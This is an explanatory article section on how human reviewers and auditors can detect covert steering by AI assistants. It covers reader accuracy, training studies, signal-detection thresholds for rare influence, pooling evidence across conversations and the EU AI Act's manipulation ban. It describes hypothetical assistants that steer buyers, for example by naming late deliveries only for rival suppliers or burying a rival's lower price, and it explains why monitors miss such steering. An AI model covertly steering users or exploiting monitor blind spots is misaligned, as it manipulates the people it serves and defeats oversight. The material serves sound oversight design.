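An influence that the average overseer cannot detect may be obvious to the best one, to an experienced professional or to a team. In the last set of articles, where the AI ones were written to avoid known clues, the five experienced readers flagged an average of 74% of the AI articles and 7% of the human ones. The best reader classified every article correctly, as did a majority vote of all five. Reader 3 detected none of the AI articles, so a researcher who hired only that reader would have called them undetectable.

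If most people are poor at the task, using the average overseer as the reference classifies the most influence as covert. That is reasonable for a claim about ordinary users. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues point out in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the EU's AI Act does not require private end users to oversee the systems they use, so nobody can expect them to have special skills. But the average is little help in judging whether an organisation could find suitable people.

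Using the best overseer as the reference sets the strictest standard, since an influence then counts as covert only if nobody tested can detect it. This standard suits a claim that no human can detect an influence. However, one exceptional reader can't check a million conversations, and the result depends on how many people the researchers test, because the top score tends to rise with the size of the group, partly through luck.

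For a company's oversight, the natural reference is a person qualified for the job, but it is hard to know which qualifications matter. People in relevant professions aren't necessarily better at detecting lies, and the study of AI text shows that people can be excellent at recognizing it without formal training. The company should therefore test its reviewers on steered and clean transcripts rather than rely on their job titles. The tests should match normal working conditions, including the workload and the small share of steered cases, because people are less likely to flag targets when they are rare.

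A team can do much better than its members. Across all five sets, the majority vote of the experienced readers was wrong about only one of 300 articles, partly because the readers noticed different things. One recognised names that the models overused, another judged whether quotations sounded natural, and a third looked at how the article flowed. When reader 3's clues stopped working, the other four could still outvote reader 3. At about $2 per reader, each article cost about $10 to check. A company might pay that for a sample of conversations but not for all of them.

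How well a team does also depends on its rule for combining votes. The figures below assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently.

| Team of five | Rule | Steered flagged | Clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All like B | Majority | 87% | 13% |
| All like A | Majority | 6% | under 0.01% |
| All like A | Any one flag is enough | 67% | 10% |

Five cautious reviewers who vote by majority catch less steering than one of them alone, even though each can distinguish steered transcripts from clean ones fairly well. Under the other voting rule, they catch two thirds of the steering. The assumption that reviewers judge independently is also optimistic, because some clean transcripts look steered to everyone, and reviewers who took the same course may look for the same clues and miss the same cases.

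Which of these references is right depends on the claim. "Our reviewers would miss this" needs evidence from those reviewers, "users won't notice" needs evidence from untrained users, and "people can't detect this" needs evidence that a good team tried and failed.

### Does training improve detection or only raise suspicion?

A training course can raise reviewers' hit rate by making them better at telling steered transcripts from clean ones, or just by making them flag more transcripts of both kinds. Research on fake news is the best-known example of how hard it is to tell which has happened.

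*Bad News* is a free online game in which players pose as fake news producers for about 15 minutes and gather followers using six techniques, such as impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. Its designers compare it to a vaccine because a weak dose of manipulation is supposed to help people recognise the real thing. After playing, people rated fake headlines as less reliable, which the designers took as evidence that the game worked.

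*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five papers on this game and a similar game about COVID-19. It measured sensitivity as the area under the ROC curve, calculated from people's ratings of both true and fake headlines.

In most of the experiments, this area hardly changed. In one by Basol and colleagues (2020), it rose from 0.73 to 0.75 among people who played *Bad News* and from 0.70 to 0.71 among people who played Tetris. The Bayes factor for the *Bad News* group favoured no improvement by about six to one. The *Bad News* players did become clearly more inclined to rate all headlines as unreliable.

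The results varied. In the largest study, with 13,564 players, the area rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But the true headlines in that study had received wide news coverage, and people already rated them close to the maximum before playing, which left little room for growing suspicion to show up in those ratings. In a study of the COVID-19 game, the area rose from 0.86 to 0.89, but it also rose from 0.84 to 0.86 in the control group.

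The original researchers mostly compared average ratings. Higham and colleagues warn that a change in people's criteria alone can alter even the difference between their ratings of true and fake items. A course that turned reviewers like A into reviewers like B would have the same effect.

### Replications and replies

Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, ran four parallel replications with 353 Canadian students. They used 24 false and 8 true posts because the original study had only three true ones. Compared with Tetris, Bad News reduced belief in false posts, as its designers had found. But it reduced belief in true posts almost as much, and it did not improve students' ability to tell true posts from false ones, measured by the area under the ROC curve. The data favoured no difference between the groups on this measure by about eight to one.

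An Indian study by Iyengar and colleagues (2023) seemed to show a real improvement among 1,002 people. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the design with 150 people of Indian nationality, varied which set came first, and found no significant improvement in discrimination. Their sample was large enough to reliably detect a change of 0.3 standard deviations, but they could easily have missed one of 0.1.

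Several of the game's designers responded by adding practice with feedback. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) compared the game alone with the game plus feedback exercises. The table gives the changes that Seabrooke and colleagues list for this and some of the other experiments. The changes are in standard deviations, not d′ values, and a positive change in suspicion means that people called a larger share of all news false.

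| Study and group | Change in discrimination | Change in suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Basol and colleagues, *Bad News* | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Basol and colleagues, Tetris | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Iyengar and colleagues, *Bad News* | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Leder and colleagues, game only | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| Leder and colleagues, game and feedback | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Feedback seems to have helped in both respects, since people's discrimination improved by a tiny 0.06 standard deviations and they became less suspicious than those who only played the game. In a separate trial with 282 people, reported in *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) gave some participants practice at sorting true from fake news, with feedback. They found no sign that discrimination differed between the practice groups, the *Bad News* players and people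 who had no training.

The strongest reply to the critics is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It covers 33 experiments with 37,025 people, far more data than the critics had, and uses the method they had asked for. It finds that both games and short videos improve discrimination without making people more suspicious overall.

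In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford says this evidence makes him think inoculation is more effective than he had believed, but he still has doubts. All 33 experiments come from the research group that promotes the method. If they share a flaw, such as fake headlines with unrealistically clear signs of manipulation, adding more experiments like them won't remove it. Stafford also cites an independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024), which found more scepticism but no improvement in telling true from false information.

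The critics' trials also come from one group, so the studies by Hoes and colleagues and by Graham and colleagues deserve particular weight. Both found that training raised suspicion without improving discrimination. For headlines without obvious signs of manipulation, short courses probably improve discrimination only slightly, if at all. Whether they also raise suspicion seems to depend on the course and the test.

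More suspicion can be useful, since it would help a cautious reviewer like A catch more steering, though with more false alarms. But a company could get the same result with a simple instruction and save the cost of a course.

### Training people and models to spot AI steering

There is much less direct evidence about AI steering. The briefings in the *AI Watchdog* experiment did not significantly increase flagging, and without false-alarm rates we can't tell whether the briefings improved detection.

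In a similar test from the study of AI-written text, Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o the guide they had compiled from the experienced readers' clues and asked it to classify the same 300 articles. The guide raised its hit rate from 71% to 76%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 8.7%. Its d′ stayed at about 2.1, which gives no sign that the guide made the model better at telling AI-written articles from human ones, though the figure is rough because it pools five sets of different difficulty. The readers may have known more than they could put into words, or the model may have been unable to apply the guide.

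### When training changes what people notice

Training can also change people's ability to tell things apart by a different amount than it changes what they say they notice. In *Subjective and objective learning effects dissociate in space and in time*, Schwiedrzik, Singer and Melloni (2011) trained people to recognise shapes that a mask at first made impossible to tell apart. People became better at identifying the shapes and also reported seeing them more clearly.

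Early in training, people identified shapes better than chance even on trials where they said they had seen nothing, but later in training they no longer did. When the researchers moved the shapes to a part of the screen where people had not practised, the improvement in identifying them disappeared, but people still reported seeing them more clearly.

The same influence could therefore be covert by one standard and not by the other, depending on when researchers tested people. After a little practice, reviewers might pick steered transcripts from pairs better than chance while still saying that nothing seemed wrong. After more practice, they might report what they detect. If the company then switched to a different assistant, they might still feel they could detect steering after losing the ability. This is only a possibility, because recognising masked shapes is very different from judging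 a conversation, but a company can check for it by measuring both reviewers' accuracy and what they report noticing after each switch.

### Why a claim of covertness needs a date

The ability to detect AI writing can disappear when the AI system changes, as it did for reader 3. Reader 2's ability declined less. This reader looked for words that AI models overuse but had never used Claude, which overuses different ones. When Claude wrote the articles, reader 2's hit rate fell from 97% to 80% and the false-alarm rate rose from 0 to 30%. All the models in the study are from 2024, so the five readers' scores don't show how well anyone would detect writing by the models of late 2026.

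People can also get better at detection as they become familiar with a source. Even with lies, people who had previously seen or heard the speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't. Steering that nobody recognises in an assistant's first month may become obvious once reviewers have seen many examples, then hard to recognise again if the developer learns which clues they use.

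The effects of a course fade too. Leder and colleagues note earlier findings that the benefits of such games decay exponentially unless people do exercises to strengthen their memory. The courses also change. *Bad News* gets regular updates, so Seabrooke and colleagues specify that their participants played the version available between 3 and 18 May 2024.

A developer who says that reviewers cannot detect an assistant's steering should therefore give the date of the test and the version of the assistant. The developer should also state how much experience the reviewers had with that assistant, what training they had received, and how long before the test they received it. Without these details, someone who repeats the test a year later and gets a different result cannot tell whether the steering or the reviewers changed.

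## Where should an alarm threshold be set when covert influence is rare?

The objective threshold, at or below which people do no better than chance, depends on what an observer can detect. The alarm threshold is the amount of evidence at which an overseer flags a case. Someone has to choose it, and the best choice depends on how common the influence is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Two companies with equally able reviewers may therefore have good reasons to choose different alarm thresholds. If one company's reviewers let more steered transcripts through because they require more evidence, the steering is no harder to detect there.

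*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the choice of threshold with breast cancer screening. Doctors who act whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might find 80% of cancers and wrongly alarm 20% of healthy women. If they act at 2%, they might find 95% and wrongly alarm 50%. Their d′ is between 1.6 and 1.7 either way, so they can't use it to choose between the two cut-offs.

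### The rule for the best cut-off

Signal detection theory has a formula for the best cut-off:

β* = [P(clean) / P(influenced)] × [(value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

β* is a likelihood ratio. The overseer should flag a case when the evidence is more than β* times as likely to come from an influenced case as from a clean one.

The formula follows from comparing the gain and loss from flagging a case. The gain from flagging an influenced case is the value of a hit plus the avoided harm of a miss. The loss from flagging a clean case is the forfeited value of a correct pass plus the harm of a false alarm. Flagging is worthwhile when the gain times the probability of influence, given the evidence, exceeds the loss times the probability that the case is clean. By Bayes' rule, the odds of influence after seeing the evidence are the prior odds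 times the likelihood ratio. β* is the likelihood ratio at which the expected gain and loss are equal.

When both distributions are normal and equally wide, evidence that lies x standard deviations above the midpoint between their averages is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from an influenced case. Setting that equal to β* gives the best criterion:

c = ln β* / d′

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, derive the same rule and warn that a criterion is optimal only for a stated goal. Accuracy is a poor goal when influence is rare. If 1 transcript in 1,000 is steered, a reviewer who never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

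Suppose instead that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, that correct decisions have zero value, and that the overseer's d′ is 2. Then β* is 999 × 1/100, or about 10, and c is 2.30/2, or about 1.15. Among 100,000 transcripts, 100 are steered. The overseer catches about 44 of them but also flags about 1,570 clean ones, so under 3% of the flags are correct.

Such a monitor is worth having by the company's valuation. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the 56 misses and 1,570 false alarms add up to about 7,200 units, compared with 10,000 if nobody flagged anything. A neutral overseer, with c at zero, would catch 84 of the steered transcripts but raise about 15,850 false alarms, for a total loss of about 17,400 units, which is worse than having no monitoring.

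### How base rates and costs move the cut-off

The table keeps d′ at 2 and shows what the best cut-off would do with 100,000 transcripts.

| Steered transcripts | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Steered transcripts caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 843 of 1,000 | 15,830 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1.15 | 44 of 100 | 1,570 | 3% |
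| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 2.3 | 1 of 10 | 48 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2.3 | 10 of 100 | 48 | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0 | 84 of 100 | 15,860 | 0.5% |

A tenfold drop in the base rate of covert influence has the same effect on the alarm threshold as a tenfold drop in the harm done by a miss. If a company reports only its hit rate, readers therefore can't tell whether a low rate reflects weak reviewers, a belief that steering is very rare, or a belief that steering is harmless.

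The harms of a miss and a false alarm are hard to compare because they usually come in different units. In an example from the National Academies, both are measured in years of life. Early detection of a slow-growing cancer gains half a year and a false positive loses 0.05 of a year, so a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive. Nobody has a comparable unit for the harm of steering a buyer towards a decent supplier, or a voter towards a candidate.

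Companies often avoid the question by deciding how many flags they can afford to check, but that limit still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If d′ is 2 and 1 in 1,000 transcripts is steered, checking 500 flags per 100,000 transcripts catches about 28 of the 100 steered ones. That limit is best only if a miss is about 40 times as bad as a false alarm. Managers who think a miss is far worse than that should pay for more checking.

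Sensitivity matters even more when influence is rare. At a d′ of 1, with the original base rate and costs, the best criterion rises to 2.3 and the overseer catches about 4 of 100 steered transcripts. At 0.48, the d′ of shoppers who used the persuasive bookselling chatbot, the best criterion rises to 4.8, and the overseer should in practice never flag a conversation.

### Finding the base rate

Kaivanto and Steel (2019) use signal detection theory to answer philosophers who argue that moral and social values should affect how much evidence scientists demand. They conclude that setting an evidence threshold requires information about base rates, in addition to values.

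The share of cases that reviewers flag is a bad estimate of the base rate. In the main example, they flag 1.6% of transcripts, sixteen times the true share of steered transcripts. An analyst can correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing by the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the analyst assumes 1.5% when the rate is really 1.57%, the estimated base rate is nearly three times the true one.

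It is safer to investigate a random sample thoroughly, such as by checking the assistant's instructions and logs as well as its wording, but the sample must be large. Ten steered transcripts among 10,000 would give a 95% interval for the rate of steering of about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. If the investigators find none, they can use a rule that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* applies to test design. If something never happens in n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. They would therefore need about 3,000 clean transcripts to conclude that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are steered.

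### What rare targets do to people

The rule gives the cut-off a company should want, but human reviewers also change their own cut-off as they learn how rare the target is. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had untrained people search for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed more tools and raised fewer false alarms when only 2% of the images contained a tool than when half did, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later studies, rarity alone raised miss rates from about 10% to 30% or 40%.

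In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, where about 1% of cases then showed cancer. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case. Six of them later read all 100 in a laboratory session, knowing it was a study.

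The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These rates correspond to a rise in c from about −0.3 to 0.2 and a fall in d′ from 1.8 to 1.4. The rise in c does not explain all the extra misses. If d′ had stayed at 1.8, radiologists with a false-alarm rate of 20% would have missed about 17% of the cancers. But with only 50 cancers and 50 clean cases, the fall in d′ could be due to chance. The two settings also differed in more than the frequency of cancer, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge.

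Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, providing the best evidence on how much of the effect is a criterion shift. When targets were rare, people's criterion was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher than when about half the cases contained one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations lower, with an interval that includes zero. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. The true criterion shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

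Other researchers think the criterion is only part of the explanation. Reviewers also decide when to stop looking, and those who expect to find nothing may stop sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to lapses of attention. They base this on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

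Raising the criterion when targets are rarer is correct under the rule if the relative harm of misses and false alarms stays the same. For a d′ of about 1.5, a drop in the base rate from 50% to 1% should raise c by about 3. The radiologists' criterion rose by less than half a unit. Whether they flagged too few cases or too many depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best c at a base rate of 1% is close to zero.

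### Feedback can reverse the effect

Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, such feedback repeatedly confirms that there was nothing to find. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, rarity made people more cautious when they received feedback and slightly less cautious when they didn't. People who had seen few targets with feedback stayed cautious in the next block of trials.

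The opposite shift is called prevalence-induced concept change. When a category becomes rare and nobody corrects people's judgments, they may begin to include milder cases in it. Reviewers of the purchasing assistant seldom learn whether a transcript really contained steering. As steering gets rarer, they might therefore begin to flag ordinary enthusiasm for a product. No one seems to have tested this with transcripts, so a company should measure its reviewers' criterion before trying to correct it.

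Detection can also depend on how rare a particular kind of target is. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Without false-alarm rates for each item, we can't tell whether players were less able to recognize the rare items or less willing to report them. Still, the figures suggest that a reviewer who catches a common steering tactic may miss a rare one, even if steering as a whole is fairly frequent.

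### Which remedies worked

Most attempts to reduce the misses have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes in 2007, such as making people respond more slowly or work in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as expected from a lower criterion.

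Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list other failed attempts to reduce the effect. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help. A forced choice, in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, eliminated the effect, but it returned when they also had to say whether the chosen item was a target.

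Becker and colleagues had more success with probes, which are known targets followed by feedback. They asked 102 students to find a T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. Mixing 50 probes into 250 ordinary trials increased the share of Ts that students found on the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed at around 1% to 2%, so Becker and colleagues attribute the gain to better sensitivity. But a small change in the criterion would be hard to see when false alarms are that rare.

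In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and the probes mainly helped them find whichever letter appeared more often in the probes. Later experiments suggested that probes work by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags to train and test their staff. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

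The known steered transcripts that a company uses to test its reviewers could also serve as probes. They would have to cover the tactics that matter, because practice at spotting false claims about deliveries may do little to help reviewers notice steering through the order of a list. The company would have to exclude the probes when it estimates the base rate.

### Adding up many conversations

An overseer with a d′ of 0.2 for single conversations would pick the steered conversation from a pair of one steered and one clean 56% of the time, which is close to guessing. The combined evidence from many conversations can still be strong. Over n conversations, the difference between steered and clean totals grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only with √n, so the combined d′ is the single-conversation d′ multiplied by √n. For 100 conversations the combined d′ is 2.0, and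 an overseer who compares 100 steered conversations with 100 clean ones should identify the steered set 92% of the time.

This is why an auditor can detect steering in the purchase totals that a reviewer misses in single transcripts. For 100 buyers, the average totals with the steering and neutral versions are two standard deviations apart, and for 1,000 buyers, they are more than six apart.

This gain requires the steering to push in the same direction each time and the auditor to add up something that the steering changes. If the assistant favours one supplier with half its users and a rival with the other half, the totals may not change at all. The auditor also has to know the total to expect without steering. If the auditor can only estimate it from another 100 buyers who used the neutral version, the d′ for purchases falls from 2.0 to 1.4, because that total also varies by chance.

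If reviewers rate each conversation on a fine scale, an analyst can add up nearly all the evidence. If they only answer yes or no, the combined d′ for 100 conversations drops from 2.0 to about 1.6 with a neutral criterion, and to about 0.7 with a c of 2, which suits rare influence. A cut-off that keeps false alarms manageable for single conversations therefore discards most of the evidence an auditor could have used, so reviewers should record ratings even for transcripts they pass.

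### When the errors are related

The square-root rule also assumes that the errors in different conversations are unrelated, but they often won't be. For example, if the favoured supplier holds a sale, clean conversations all look more steered that week. The table shows the combined d′ for different levels of correlation between the evidence from any two conversations, excluding correlation caused by the steering itself.

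| Correlation | 1 conversation | 100 conversations | 1,000 conversations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 6.3 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

These values come from d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)), where ρ is the correlation. Even a correlation of 0.05 removes most of the gain, and reading more conversations barely helps. Running the neutral version at the same time works better, because a sale affects both versions and its effect cancels out in the comparison. Several conversations with one user about one order should count as a single unit, as *Measuring the Human Contribution* recommends for test questions that share material.

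A second opinion also adds less when its errors are related to those of the first. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* explains that a person who misses 30% of targets at random will miss only 9% of them twice, but will probably miss a hard-to-see target both times. Wolfe and colleagues (2024) found that most misses in a basic search task were random, so repeated checks should help there, but misses on misleading transcripts may be less random.

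Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied second opinions in ten datasets, including medical diagnoses and news headlines. A person and an AI system judged each case separately, and another person decided when they disagreed. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than letting one person see the AI's advice. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker sided against the AI only 47% of the time. People and the AI tended to find the same cases difficult.

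### Rare conversations or rare systems

Influence can be rare because an assistant steers only a few of its conversations, or because only a few assistants steer at all. Combining evidence across an assistant's conversations helps detection much more when few assistants steer but those few do it constantly.

If an assistant steers one conversation in ten, the average effect per conversation is a tenth of what it would be if it steered them all. A d′ of 0.2 per steered conversation then gives a combined d′ of only about 0.2 over 100 conversations, and the auditor needs about 10,000 conversations to reach 2.0. If the assistant steers one in 1,000, the auditor needs about 100 million, so the company has to find better evidence in individual transcripts or group them by something correlated with the steering, such as the product or the type of user.

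Suppose that one assistant in 1,000 steers, and that it does so in every conversation. An auditor who examines 100 independent conversations from each assistant has a d′ of 2.0. If missing a steering assistant is still 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the calculation is the same as in the original example, with assistants in place of transcripts. The auditor catches 44% of steering assistants, and under 3% of the assistants flagged are steering. With 1,000 conversations from each, the auditor catches nearly all steering assistants and raises about 20 false alarms among 100,000 assistants.

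### What a threshold policy should report

People can't judge an alarm threshold without knowing how it was chosen. A policy for the main example might contain these entries.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity, with its interval | d′ of 2.0 (1.6 to 2.4), from about 300 steered and 300 clean test transcripts |
| Criterion | c of 1.15, which flags 44% of steered and 1.6% of clean transcripts |
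| Base-rate assumption | 1 in 1,000 (0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000), from a random sample of 10,000 |
| Costs | One miss is as bad as 100 false alarms; correct decisions count as zero |
| Unit of review | One complete transcript |

The results are sensitive to the intervals. If reviewers flag 1.6% of clean transcripts, they catch 29% of steered ones at a d′ of 1.6 and 60% at a d′ of 2.4. Over the range of base rates in the table, the best c falls from 1.5 to 0.9.

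The company should also measure the false-alarm rate directly, using many more clean transcripts than it needs for a rough estimate of d′. A strict cut-off lies in the tail of the clean distribution, where the assumption of equal widths is least reliable. If the standard deviation of clean transcripts' scores is 20% larger than the company assumed, the same cut-off produces about 3,650 false alarms per 100,000 clean transcripts instead of 1,570.

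## Which standard of awareness does EU law apply?

The EU's AI Act deals with unnoticed influence in two articles, but neither specifies a hit rate, a false-alarm rate or any other measure of awareness. Article 5(1)(a) bans some AI systems that distort people's decisions by subliminal, manipulative or deceptive means. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

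### The four parts of the ban

Article 5(1)(a) applies to those who supply an AI system and those who deploy it. They break the law only if all of these are true:

1. The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The technique is meant to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, or has that effect.
3. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
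4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add that a plausible causal link must connect the technique, the distortion and the harm. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Suppose the purchasing assistant steers buyers by mentioning late deliveries only for rival firms. Everything it writes may be true, but EU consumer law, which the Commission uses as a guide, treats even accurate information as misleading if the way it is presented distorts the decision. To make an informed decision, a buyer must also know how the AI system might affect their behaviour, and a buyer who thinks the advice is impartial does not know this.

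It is hard to show that the steering changed any one decision. Even among people who bought from the favoured supplier, it swayed only one in six. The persuasive bookselling chatbot swayed at least 56% of those who chose a sponsored book. But the Commission doesn't require proof for each person. The system only has to be likely to have such effects or capable of having them, judged by scientific methods and data on its real-life impact. A randomised comparison with a neutral version would be good evidence of this.

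The assistant would probably escape the ban because the fourth condition requires significant harm, and buying from a decent supplier isn't one. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but says that the effect on individuals must be material and significant in each case. Costing a million buyers a few cents each therefore doesn't seem to qualify. Consumer law has no such harm threshold and might still prohibit the practice.

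### Influence that people notice but cannot resist

Recital 29, a passage in the Act's preamble that helps courts interpret the ban, describes two kinds of technique. One uses audio, image or video stimuli that people cannot perceive. The other is manipulation or deception that impairs people's free choice, whether they are not consciously aware of it or notice it but cannot control or resist it.

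Influence that people notice but cannot resist is not covert. Users could reliably recognise an AI companion's emotional pressure, with a d′ of 3, and still be unable to break away. The supplier could not defend itself by showing that users had noticed the pressure, because only the "subliminal" part of the ban depends on people being unaware. The Commission does say, however, that manipulation uses covert techniques "in most cases".

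An influence is not illegal just because people are unaware of it. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The ban does not apply because the temporary discomfort of quitting is not a significant harm. Recital 29 also allows medical treatment that meets legal and medical standards, and it does not treat common, lawful commercial practices such as advertising as manipulative in themselves.

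### What "subliminal" means in the guidelines

The Act does not define "subliminal". According to the Commission, subliminal techniques work beyond ("below or above") the threshold of conscious awareness. They must be capable of influencing people who remain unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values and opinions. This nearly matches the broad definition Bermúdez and colleagues had proposed.

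People notice a stimulus that is above the threshold of awareness, so the word "above" makes sense only if they can notice the stimulus without realising that it is influencing them.

The guidelines' examples do not share one standard either. The first four rows of the table are the guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques, and the last comes from Recital 29. The answers are inferred from the descriptions.

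| Technique | Would people say they noticed it? | Could they detect it if told what to look for? |
|---|---|---|
| Text flashed briefly during a video | No | Possibly |
| Images or sounds the senses cannot detect | No | No |
| An image embedded in another image | No | Possibly |
| Misdirection, which draws attention away from other content | Often not | Usually |
| Pressure that people notice but cannot resist | Yes | Yes |

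Flashed text fits a perceptual test of awareness, because the Commission describes it as technically visible but too fast for the conscious mind to register. It is therefore below the subjective threshold, but whether it is also below the objective one depends on how long it appears.

Stimuli that the senses cannot detect would meet the objective standard, but they cannot influence anyone if the senses register nothing at all. The example works only if the brain responds to something that people cannot detect even when they have to guess. The research on hidden words and numbers shows that such effects are hard to demonstrate.

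Misdirection doesn't meet a perceptual test, because people can perceive the information it draws their attention away from. If an assistant fills the screen with praise for one supplier and puts a rival's lower price at the bottom, anyone told to look for the price will find it, but the buyer doesn't notice being steered. The list also includes "temporal manipulation", in which a system alters people's sense of time and makes them impatient, perhaps without their knowing why.

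Together, the definition and examples come closest to the subjective standard, applied to the influence as well as the stimulus. A company therefore could not easily defend itself by showing that users do better than chance in a forced-choice test.

However, the Commission also says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines. A narrow reading is hard to reconcile with a definition that includes anyone who does not know how an influence works. A court that read the bans narrowly could limit "subliminal" to stimuli that people do not perceive and still treat misdirection as manipulative or deceptive.

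The guidelines contain a third possible test. They describe manipulation as often leading people to decisions they might not have made if fully aware of the influences on them. Researchers could apply this test by telling some people about the steering and seeing whether they choose differently. In the bookselling experiments, most people who wanted their book still wanted it after learning how the chatbot had promoted it. By this test, much of the steering that shoppers missed did not change whether they wanted the book.

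### Whose awareness counts?

The Commission considers a technique's likely effect on an "average" individual in the targeted group to decide whether the technique impairs people's decisions. The idea comes from consumer law, in which the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Courts judge how such a person would typically react, without requiring proof that a practice swayed a certain percentage of consumers. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that this definition allows for the possibility that cognitive biases impair a person's decisions.

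The guidelines refer only to "the person" when they discuss awareness. If an authority applied the standard of the average individual here too, its conclusion could differ from what experiments find. About 78% of people who used the persuasive bookselling chatbot said they noticed no bias, but a court might decide that a reasonably observant shopper would have noticed it.

When manipulation is personalised, the Commission allows authorities to consider specific individuals instead. This suits chatbots, which adapt every conversation to the user. But an authority would then have to rely heavily on what that user says they noticed, because one correct answer in a forced-choice test could be luck.

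### Is the ban too weak or too broad?

*Regulating AI* (Zhong et al., 2024) discusses criticism that Article 5 offers too little protection and proposes changes to its wording on manipulation. *Regulating the Unseen* (Denemark, 2025) calls the notion of significant harm ambiguous and points out that the Act does not classify subliminal systems as high-risk. A system that uses subliminal techniques without causing significant harm therefore doesn't automatically need human oversight under Article 14.

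Denemark uses the word "subliminal" broadly. The article's "subliminal methods" include deepfakes, targeting people by their psychological profile, and using bots to spread messages. People can usually see or hear all of these, but they may not realize that a video is fake, that someone chose a message for them personally, or that a message's apparent popularity comes from bots.

The opposite concern is that such a broad concept covers harmless or welcome uses. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Playing with the Brain* notes that the ban makes no general exception for people who consent, only one for medical treatment. By contrast, EU data protection law lets companies process even sensitive personal data with informed consent. The Commission reads the ban more leniently, saying that a system using subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language is not manipulative if it is transparent and users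 freely choose it. Since the Act's text contains no such exception, a company relying on this example would take a legal risk.

The harm requirement makes the ban less likely to overreach, but it also means that the ban would not protect against covert influence in general, even if "subliminal" were precisely defined.

### What Article 14 expects overseers to detect

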